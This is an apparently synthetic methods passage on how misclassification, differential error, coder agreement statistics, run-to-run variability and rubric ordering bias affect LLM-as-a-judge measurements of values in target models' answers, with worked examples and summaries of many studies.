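The measured rate of yes answers is the share the coder correctly marks yes plus the share it wrongly marks yes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that correctly marks 90% of true yes answers (sensitivity 0.9) and 70% of true no answers (specificity 0.7). This judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. A model with a true rate of 20% would score 42%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%.

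Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one whose codes are unrelated to the truth. If the coder's error rates are the same for every target model, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. In the example, J is 0.6, so the true gap of 70 points appears as 42. These errors make target models look more alike than they are, but they do not reverse the models' expected order as long as J is positive.

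False positives matter most for rare values. If 2% of a target model's answers appeal to tradition, and the coder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed rate is 6.7%. Almost three quarters of the answers coded as traditional are mistakes. Raising specificity to 0.99 would lower the observed rate to 2.8%, while perfect sensitivity would barely change it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same dependence in estimates of how much online content breaks a platform's rules. In a codebook with 301 values, like the one in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, most categories are bound to be rare, so a coder can be right about nearly every answer and still greatly inflate many of the totals.

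### Errors that differ between target models

The coder's error rates can differ between target models. Suppose two models each appeal to tradition in 40% of their answers. One does so plainly, and the coder detects 95% of those appeals (a sensitivity of 0.95). The other hedges, and the coder detects only 75%. Specificity is 0.95 for both.

| | Plain model | Hedging model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 40% |
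| Correctly coded yes | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% | 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% | 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% |
| Observed rate | 41% | 33% |

This is differential coding error, and it produces an 8-point gap between two models that don't differ. With enough answers, the gap would be statistically significant. The usual check on a coder would probably not reveal the problem, because 91% of the codes for a mixed sample of both models' answers would match the gold labels (labels treated as correct). Differential error can also hide a real difference. A hedging model with a true rate of 51% would be observed at 41%, the same as the plain model.

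Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can widen a false gap between them. If the researcher measures sensitivity and specificity only on the plain model's answers, the corrected scores are 40% for the plain model and 31% for the hedging one, and the false gap grows from 8 points to 9.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more serious case in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from a benchmark of academic knowledge, and an LLM judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared by both models put it 33 points behind. The order was also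 wrong with a second judge, and the shared correction again enlarged the error. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and J differed much less between them, but the uncorrected verdicts still put Gemma about 4 points behind.

Few value coders are likely to be as poor as the biology judges. Röttger and colleagues' stance coder, for example, matched human labels almost perfectly. But the same mechanism can operate in any subject if target models differ in style in a way that affects how easily the coder detects the value being coded. Hedging is an obvious candidate for such a difference.

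Researchers often have to assume that error rates carry over from one group to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on a labelled sample. The sample contained no pairs in which both comments came from human reviewers, yet the paper applied the same rates to such pairs and described this as plausible but untested. A value study can avoid relying on this kind of assumption by collecting gold labels for answers from every target model it compares.

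### What one judge under one prompt can show

Gold labels are expensive, so statistics that don't need them are attractive. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a separate project from *CyclicJudge*, that such statistics cannot isolate the judge's contribution when a single judge uses a single prompt. Estimating a variance component for the judge requires something about the judge to vary. Otherwise, the judge's errors merge with the other components, just as a single coder's bias merged with the variance between target models.

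Zhu tested the argument on 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu built every answer from a chosen subset of them, so Zhu knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each claim as present or absent. Its output was usable for 180 answers.

One of the statistics was KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no items:

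KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

where K is the number of items on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers that contain item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that contain some of the items tend to contain the others too. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones. Anyone who read 0.52 as a mediocre mark for the judge would have to give a perfect judge the same mark.

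The match is partly a coincidence. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, and if those errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. They were concentrated in particular answers and questions, which made the verdicts more consistent with each other and raised the coefficient. Because only 13 questions were left in the analysis, the 95% interval for the difference in KR-20 is wide (−0.073 to 0.074), so the experiment does not establish that judge errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

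The stronger evidence comes from Zhu's simulations, which held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in their number of claims. When all the answers had the same expected number of claims, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the expected number ranged from one to nine out of ten, it averaged 0.68. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate could get almost the same KR-20 (0.451 and 0.457) if the second scored a more varied set of answers. Similarly, a checklist of values would give a low KR-20 if all the answers expressed about the same number of values, however good the coder was.

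Two other statistics in the study have a similar defect. One is a version of the Phi coefficient for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge's decisions were correct for 92.8% of answers, but this coefficient was 0.60 for the judge's verdicts and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts. The other, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of claims. It was 0.78 for the error-free verdicts.

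Zhu recommends that researchers report how varied the scored answers are, give each reliability coefficient next to its value on gold labels, and avoid comparing the pass-or-fail Phi coefficient with accuracy. The most useful recommendation is to report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims, both overall and for each line of the checklist. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones. In the misclassification formula, these rates give totals that are too high by 0.46 claims on average, which is what Zhu observed. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so error rates for each line would show a researcher which ones to rewrite. For a value study, the equivalent is a pair of error rates for each category in the codebook. Researchers should also calculate these rates for each target model, because they can differ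 between models.

### Varying the rubric's phrasing

For researchers without gold labels, Zhu proposes testing how much the judge's scores change when the scoring instruction is reworded. The researcher writes several paraphrases of the instruction and has the judge score every answer under each one, using the same checklist. The researcher then divides the variance in scores into differences between answers, differences between phrasings and a residual. Because a study normally uses only one phrasing, Zhu recommends calculating the Phi coefficient for a single phrasing rather than for the average of several.

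This works even for a judge that rerunning could not test because it always gives the same score under the same prompt. Zhu simulated such a judge, with scores that depended on the phrasing. With three phrasings, the design gave an average coefficient of 0.865, but the middle 90% of coefficients across 200 simulated studies ran from 0.667 to 0.988, so three phrasings are too few for a dependable answer. Zhu did not run the phrasing study on the real judge.

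Results for one judge may not apply to another. In the multilingual study *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%. Changing the strategy is a bigger change than paraphrasing, but Messing found a similar pattern for prompt wording on a safety benchmark, where wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score and its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%.

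A value study would need to adapt Zhu's design, which measures how much phrasing changes the scores of individual answers. A comparison of target models depends on whether phrasing changes some models' scores more than others', so the researcher would have to score every model's answers under every phrasing and estimate the interaction between model and phrasing. The paraphrases must also keep the meaning of each category, because redefining "tradition", for example, would change what the study measures.

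Even then, the method detects only errors that depend on the wording. If the coder missed the hedging model's appeals to tradition equally often under every paraphrase, the phrasing variance would be zero and the false 8-point gap would remain.

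## How far coders agree

Error rates can only be calculated against gold labels, which usually come from people, and people don't always agree. Researchers therefore have two or more coders label the same answers separately and measure how often their labels match. Many now treat an LLM judge as another coder. Match rates are easy to misread because even coders who assigned labels at random would match fairly often.

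### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 answers. Each labels 10 of them "agree" and the remaining 90 "other", but only 2 answers get "agree" from both coders.

| | Second coder: agree | Second coder: other |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: agree | 2 | 8 |
| First coder: other | 8 | 82 |

They match on 84 answers, so raw agreement is 84%. But if each had handed out 10 "agree" labels at random, they would still have matched on about 82 answers, because the chance of a match is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

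kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

Kappa is 1 if the coders always match, 0 if they match as often as they would by chance, and negative if they match less often. Like Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha works for more than two coders, and it can also account for the order of the categories.

On a widely used scale from 1977, agreement scores from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled legal arguments, reprints this scale. These names are only conventions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement, but notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

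Real data can be as lopsided as the example. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed an LLM's annotations of 25 records of AI systems doing research. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". The paper therefore prefers an adjusted kappa that calculates chance agreement as if all categories were equally common. With two categories, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the two invented coders would get 0.68 instead of 0.11. For a researcher who wants to know which answers agree with a statement, 0.11 is the better guide, because only two of the 18 answers that either coder labelled "agree" got that label from both.

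Kappa also depends on what share of the answers express the value being coded. Suppose two coders each label 90% of answers correctly, whatever the correct label, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers express the value, but 0.25 if only 5% do. Kappas from studies of different texts are therefore only roughly comparable.

A low kappa doesn't always mean that the coders' totals will differ. Both coders in the table would report that 10% of the answers agree, although they mostly count different answers as agreeing. Totals can also differ when kappa is high, if the coders match on most answers but one of them consistently errs in favour of a particular category.

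### Values in people's own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) coded 1,500 survey answers in which people from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. The codebook was a list of values adapted from Schwartz's theory. For each value a respondent mentioned, coders marked whether it was wanted, unwanted or mixed. One person and an LLM each coded the whole set, and a second person coded a 10% sample.

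On that sample, the weighted average kappa across categories was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the LLM. On the full set, it was 0.51 between the first person and the LLM. The LLM agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Its slightly higher kappa means little, because the first person had seen the LLM's results before coding and noticed that this made them more alert to requests for obedience. The second person had not seen the results.

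The human coders disagreed mainly because each interpreted certain codes, such as "Helpful, Friendship & Love", consistently but differently from the others. The LLM assigned codes more freely than the first human coder, so its counts were higher, although nine of their ten most common values were the same. In a study of target models, coding this freely would inflate figures such as "this model appeals to fairness in 30% of its answers".

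Longer texts can be interpreted in more ways. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 two-hour interviews with residents of China about their hopes and anxieties. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, picked the most prominent values from a list of 58, which the researchers grouped into Schwartz's ten values. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.389. A majority vote then decided the top three values for each interview.

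Four language models each chose the top three values in the interview, under several prompts and reading it either whole or in parts. The best, Qwen3, had an average F1 of 0.57. F1 is 1 if a coder finds every correct category and adds no wrong ones. Qwen3's score was close to a single expert's when compared with the majority of the others, although Qwen3 was worse at ranking the three values. Because the experts agreed so little with each other, matching a typical expert is a low standard.

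All four models also assigned security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or may be biased towards that value. Twelve interviews are too few to determine which explanation is correct.

### Inferred values against questionnaire scores

Another way to check a coder is to compare its scores with people's own accounts of their values. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people chatted casually with a chatbot for about a month and completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A language model then answered the questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

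The model's scores matched people's own scores exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point on the six-point scale in 63.6%. The rank correlation was about 0.58. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses more than small ones, was highest for humility, at 0.48. The model's answers to items on the same value were about as consistent with each other as people's answers were (median reliability was 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for people), so checking consistency would not have revealed the mismatch.

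One error came from treating silence about a value as opposition to it. A participant gave national security and stability 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, the participant began to doubt his answer. A judge that codes a target model's answers can make the same mistake by scoring a value low when the question gave no reason to mention it. GPV avoids this by leaving a value unmeasured when it doesn't come up.

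The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. One participant admitted misreading some of its items. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, a quarter thought the model's profile described them better.

### When coding errors change the conclusion

Some survey research data provide unusually good gold labels for coding open answers. *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used 5,072 answers in which members of a German survey panel explained why they took part. Two researchers had sorted the answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91, and a more senior expert had settled the remaining disagreements.

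Three language models then coded the same answers. With only the category names in the prompt, the average F1 across categories was 0.67 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Mistral NeMo and 0.34 for Llama 3.2. The models did very well on common, easily recognized reasons such as payment, interest and fun, but badly on the catch-all categories, where F1 was between 0.02 and 0.3.

This unevenness changed the results. "Other" was one of the human coders' five most common categories, but the models used it much less. Llama and Mistral also coded curiosity more often than the human coders did. The models' instructions were to make their best guess in hard cases, which may have discouraged them from using "other". In a value study, the equivalent mistake would be assigning a stance or a value to answers that belong in "neither", which would make an even-handed target model look opinionated.

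Only GPT-4o reproduced the human distribution, and only after further training on 4,048 of the human-coded answers. The researchers tested it on the other 1,024.

Coding errors, by contrast, hardly affected the result in Hudde and Taflinger's *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (2026). In the study, 1,419 young Americans said whether they would date someone from the other political party and why. The two researchers devised 15 codes, grouped them under "willing", "unwilling", "depends" and "other", and agreed on a benchmark code for each answer. Two student assistants and eight language models then coded the answers using the same written instructions.

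The students' kappas against the benchmark were 0.65 and 0.66, and their kappa with each other was 0.60. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest kappa against the benchmark, 0.72, while the smallest models from OpenAI and Mistral scored considerably lower than the students. The benchmark consists of the researchers' own readings, so agreement with it measures how well the students and models reproduced those readings from about two pages of instructions.

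Hudde and Taflinger then used the codes to predict how respondents reacted to fictional dating profiles. People coded as unwilling reacted much more negatively to a profile from the other party, people coded as "depends" reacted moderately, and the rest hardly reacted. The estimates were almost identical whether the codes came from the researchers, the students or the models. One likely explanation is that this analysis needed only the four broad groups. Confusing two reasons for being unwilling lowers kappa on the 15 codes but leaves the respondent in the same group. The same kind of confusion could change the results of a value study that reports which reasons a target model gives.

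### Plain stance and interpretive categories

Agreement is likely to be high on plain stance and lower on categories that need more interpretation. The best test has the same coders code the same texts for different categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, using replies from 14 language models to users who had challenged the models' earlier answers. Llama 3.3 70B coded all 32,340 replies, one expert coded 320 of them, and a second expert coded 100 of those 320.

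The coders agreed closely on whether a reply contained an apology, with a kappa of 0.91 between the two people and 0.94 between the judge and the first person. They agreed much less on whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim, with kappas of 0.54 and 0.52. When Alnasser and colleagues merged these four outcomes into two, roughly keeping the claim or giving it up, both kappas rose to 0.67, so much of the disagreement was about how far the model had backed away from its claim.

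Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's responses. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets. "Overt harm" covers requests involving violence, crime and similar subjects, while "regulated advice" covers advice in fields such as finance and some automated decisions.

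| Question for the judge | Overt harm | Regulated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

In the overt harm column, agreement follows the expected pattern, since refusals are visible in the wording and cultural sensitivity isn't. But when judging whether a response was safe, the judges agreed fairly well in one column and no better than chance in the other. Researchers therefore have to check a coder's reliability on a category using the kind of text they will study. The refusal figures for regulated advice again show the effect of a dominant category, because GPT-4o-mini almost never refused those requests.

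Agreement was low in some studies of interpretive coding. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), agreement between people (alpha) was 0.38 on whether a text evaluates something at all, and at most 0.19 on a narrower category called Judgement. The LLMs agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on all the narrower categories. In the University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree*, annotators could assign up to three values to each Finnish or Slovenian text. Agreement was poor on every measure except kappa for the Finnish texts, which was just above 0.2.

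Other results contradict this. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, one of the simplest forms of stance coding. All four agreed on only 37.5% of the statements, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.397. Alpha was higher, at 0.558, because it treats a disagreement between "neutral" and "support" as smaller than one between "oppose" and "support".

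Target models' own answers can be just as hard to classify. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated the stance of 200 free-text answers from language models. On average, any two raters gave the same rating to 54.5% of the answers and came within one point of each other on 90.6%. The students who checked Samway and colleagues' judge had very similar results. The near-perfect agreement on stance in Röttger and colleagues' study is probably due in large part to prompts that demanded a clear position.

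Agreement on values can also be high. Two annotators in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.75 on which of Schwartz's values were present in a text, and 0.81 when they also coded whether the text encouraged or discouraged acting on them. An LLM judge reached about 0.62 on 240 examples annotated by people. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports a similar gap for stance in sentences about the Russo-Ukrainian war, with a kappa of 0.77 between two people but 0.62 and 0.58 between the LLM and each of them.

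The next table ranks some of the results for human coders. The figures come from different measures and texts, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Study | What people coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| von der Heyde and colleagues | Reason for joining a survey, 22 categories | kappa 0.91 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Whether a reply apologizes | kappa 0.91 |
| *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* | Stance in news sentences | kappa 0.77 |
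| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Presence of Schwartz's values | kappa 0.75 |
| Hudde and Taflinger | Views on dating across parties, 15 codes | kappa 0.60 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | What happened to the model's claim | kappa 0.54 |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Values wanted from AI | kappa 0.49 |
| *Beyond Polarization* | Stance of statements, 3 categories | Fleiss' kappa 0.40 |
| Kostina and colleagues | Main values in long interviews | alpha 0.39 |

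Agreement on stance is high in some studies and low in others, and the same is true of reasons and values. How openly the text states what the coder is looking for seems to matter more than which of these is being coded. The German panel members wrote each reason on its own line, usually one at a time, so coders had little trouble even with 22 categories. A statement that leans slightly one way is hard to code even with three. However, this explanation was made to fit the results, and the studies also differ in how well the coders were trained.

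The best-known collections of value labels rely on quick judgements. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of 9,324 arguments for 54 values. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which uses 5,270 of these arguments, reports that annotators spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each one, or about three seconds per value if they considered all 54. All the annotators of this subset had a Western background, so even labels they agreed on might not hold for readers elsewhere.

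### Repeated runs of one judge

An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers, because language models normally pick each word partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. These differences were concentrated in certain tasks. For each judge, this rate exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the tasks, while the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other.

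Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, cut the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But the judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks, a kappa of 0.51. Taking the majority of 50 votes removes most of the random variation, so much of this disagreement must come from consistent differences between the judges. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes both kinds of disagreement more likely. The judges were also comparing quality, not coding values.

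Sorting answers into categories appears to be more repeatable. When Hudde and Taflinger ran GPT-5.2 three times, pairs of runs gave the same codes for 92% to 94% of the answers. Models that could be run at a temperature of zero repeated more than 99% of their codes. Von der Heyde and colleagues got identical codes from two runs of Mistral NeMo, but its average F1 with the basic prompt was only 0.40.

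Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested self-consistency more strictly by translating or paraphrasing the responses while trying to preserve their meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments of whether regulated advice was safe had an alpha of 0.58 across six languages and 0.65 across paraphrases, but the alpha among the six judges on the same question was around zero. Haiku labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges labelled far fewer unsafe, a difference that rerunning Haiku alone would not have revealed.

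Coders can disagree even when they have the same instructions. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three LLM judges labelled texts about treatment using the same prompts, and their average kappa was 0.118.

### Shared errors and ambiguous texts

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. In the earlier example of the plain and hedging models, if a second coder made exactly the same mistakes as the first, kappa would be 1 and the false 8-point gap would remain. People from similar backgrounds can share errors, just as LLM judges can.

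Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the cause may be a careless coder, a vague codebook or a text that supports more than one reading. In Hudde and Taflinger's study, both students matched the benchmark on 55.6% of answers. The language models also did very well on those answers and much worse on the rest, which suggests that the difficulty lay largely in the answers or the codes. Zhang and colleagues similarly blamed a vague specification for most of the disagreements among their compliance judges.

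Ambiguity does not always explain why coders disagree. Alnasser and colleagues found that their judge agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other on what happened to a model's claim (kappas of 0.52 and 0.54), and concluded that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. But when the two people agreed on one of the four outcomes, the judge chose the same outcome only 44.9% of the time. Those replies were evidently clear enough for two people to code the same way, so there was a separate problem with the judge that could not be seen from the similar kappas.

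Comparing an LLM judge with individual people can also make the judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Polarization*, the LLM was at least as close to the consensus of three raters as the fourth rater was in 150 of 160 comparisons. Ties counted in the LLM's favour, and the test favours coders who often choose "neutral", which is never more than one point from the consensus on a three-point scale.

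Kostina and colleagues found that the variation in a model's value codes across prompts was at most a rough guide to how much the experts disagreed about the same values. The correlation between the two was 0.457 for the best model and lower for the others. If the relationship were stronger, researchers could use a model's variation to find ambiguous answers without human coders.

Even a correct code may not capture what the respondent meant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded 49% of respondents as wanting truthfulness, but some of them wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion, and a few wanted the AI to state unpopular views. Correct codes can also hide an attitude that respondents share. *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* (Hobbs and Green, 2025) gives the example of three people who strongly disapprove of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. One may mention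 "free enterprise", another the "individual mandate" and the third "socialism", and a coder could correctly put their answers in three different categories.

Hobbs and Green compared coding methods using surveys that had asked the same people the same open questions more than once. Narrow hand-coded categories were less stable over time than scores from a statistical method that links different words people use to express similar attitudes. Researchers could similarly test a target model by asking about the same value in several wordings and checking whether the codes stay the same.

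## Experiments that keep the text and change the rubric

An LLM judge with a rubric is answering a multiple-choice question, so the most direct test of the relocation claim is to have it score the same texts twice, changing only the rubric. If the scores differ by more than they would between repeated runs with the same rubric, the change of rubric must have affected them.

In most of these experiments, the judges scored texts for quality or toxicity (how abusive a text is), not for the values they expressed. How far the results apply to value coding depends on why changing the rubric changed the scores.

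### Position bias in a list of scores

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour particular places in a rubric's list of scores. If the list always ran from 1 to 5 and most texts deserved a 4, even an unbiased judge would mostly choose the fourth place. The researchers therefore used ten orders: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and the five rotations of the reversed list. Across these, every score appears in every place twice, so a judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserved.

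Six judges from three model families scored short stories, news article summaries, and chatbot answers to two collections of general questions. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last places for the stories and summaries.

| Judge | Stories, first | Stories, last | Summaries, first | Summaries, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
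| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position almost three times as often as the first. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the judge as well as the rubric's layout.

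Gemma-3-27B's bias was weaker on chatbot answers, the texts most like those in a value study. The model chose the option listed last for 26.2% of the answers in one collection and 25.1% in the other. However, the prompts for these answers also included a reference answer, which may have made the model rely less on the list.

A judge that favours the last option in a list scores answers too high when the list ends with the highest score and too low when it ends with the lowest. In the hurricane shelter study by Samway and colleagues, the coding prompt listed the categories from endorsement to rejection. A judge with Gemma-3-27B's bias would have made target models look more opposed to the restrictions than they were, and reversing the list would have made them look more favourable. The shelter study used GPT-4.1 as its judge, which Xu and colleagues did not test, so it could favour either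 end of the list or have little or no bias.

### Why hedged answers are more exposed

Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of position from the effect of the text. It gives each option a total strength:

strength = fit to the text + the judge's general tendency to give that score + the effect of its place in the list.

The odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the difference between their strengths. The standard deviation of the position effect across the five places ranged from 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B.

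A score's position matters most when the text of the answer doesn't clearly favour one score. Suppose two positions differ by 0.72 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.72, or about 2. If the text makes two scores equally likely, the one in the favoured position has a 67% chance of being chosen instead of 50%. But if the text makes one score 50 times as likely as the other, putting that score in the worse position lowers its chance only from 98% to 96%.

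If value coding works in the same way, position bias would affect hedged answers but barely affect blunt ones, causing differential coding error. For example, if the categories are listed from support to opposition, a judge that favours later categories would lower the support scores of a target model that hedges, but hardly change those of a model that takes clear positions.

Changing the prompt didn't remove the bias either. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced the spread of the position effect by only 1%, and asking for step-by-step checking reduced it by 8%. Writing the same descriptions as prose instead of a list increased the spread by 21%. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale helped most, reducing the spread by about a third. Raising the temperature made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

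### The order of the criteria

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of criteria, such as coherence and relevance, while keeping each score scale fixed. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the average score depended on where the criterion appeared in the list. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.8.

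The same thing could happen when a judge scores an answer on all ten of Schwartz's values in one prompt. If the list always has the same order, the effect would tend to raise or lower the same values for every target model. It would then bias a comparison of benevolence and security within one model more than a comparison of two models on security.

### Changes in individual scores and in rankings

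To see whether rubric order affects practical decisions, Xu and colleagues ranked four answers or summaries for each prompt in two ways. One ranking used scores averaged over the ten balanced orders, and the other used scores from ten repeats of the ordinary 1-to-5 order. The top-ranked text changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias on average, it changed on 21% to 38%.

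Some of the winners may have changed because averaging broke ties, rather than because of position bias. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs with one order nearly always give the same whole number, so several texts can easily tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders produces decimals that break the ties.

The figures also apply to single prompts. A target model's average over hundreds of answers would be much more reliable than a judgement about which answer best expresses a value.

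Averaging over different orders brought some judges closer to human scores. The correlation with human scores was significantly higher than with repeats of the standard order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and the largest gain was 0.083. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten orders, and five gave about 85%. Repeating the standard order ten times gave 8%. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as the balanced set.

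### Score labels and reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested other features of the rubric. Five judges scored responses from four datasets, first with an ordinary list of scores from 1 to 5 and then with one feature changed at a time. The next table gives the percentage of scores that changed on the largest dataset (2,780 responses).

| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
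|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List runs from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| List in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters E to A replace numbers | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals replace numbers | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer worth 5 added | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

Some scores would have changed even with an unchanged rubric. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents inconsistent ratings from LLM judges, and Li and colleagues did not subtract the changes that identical runs would produce. But they set the temperature to zero, and at that setting Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict only 3% to 8% of the time. Most of the rates in the table are far higher, though Yagubyan's judges had the different task of comparing pairs of answers.

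The changes were usually small. Reversing the list changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points across all responses, or about 1.2 points among the responses whose scores changed. Reordering and relabelling left the overall distribution of scores largely unchanged for every judge except Qwen3-8B. This suggests that many of the changes offset each other.

GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose only from 0.57 to 0.58 when the list ran from 5 to 1, and it fell slightly with letters. Li and colleagues found that letters improved accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 in most cases, while Roman numerals usually reduced it. The best labels for one judge may therefore work poorly for another. Letters could also create a problem specific to values, because people use them as school grades. A rubric that gives an A to strong support for tradition could suggest that supporting tradition is good.

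Li and colleagues advise against putting the scores in random order, whereas Xu and colleagues recommend averaging over several random orders. The two recommendations are compatible. A single random order can make a judge less accurate, but averaging the results from several orders partly cancels the errors.

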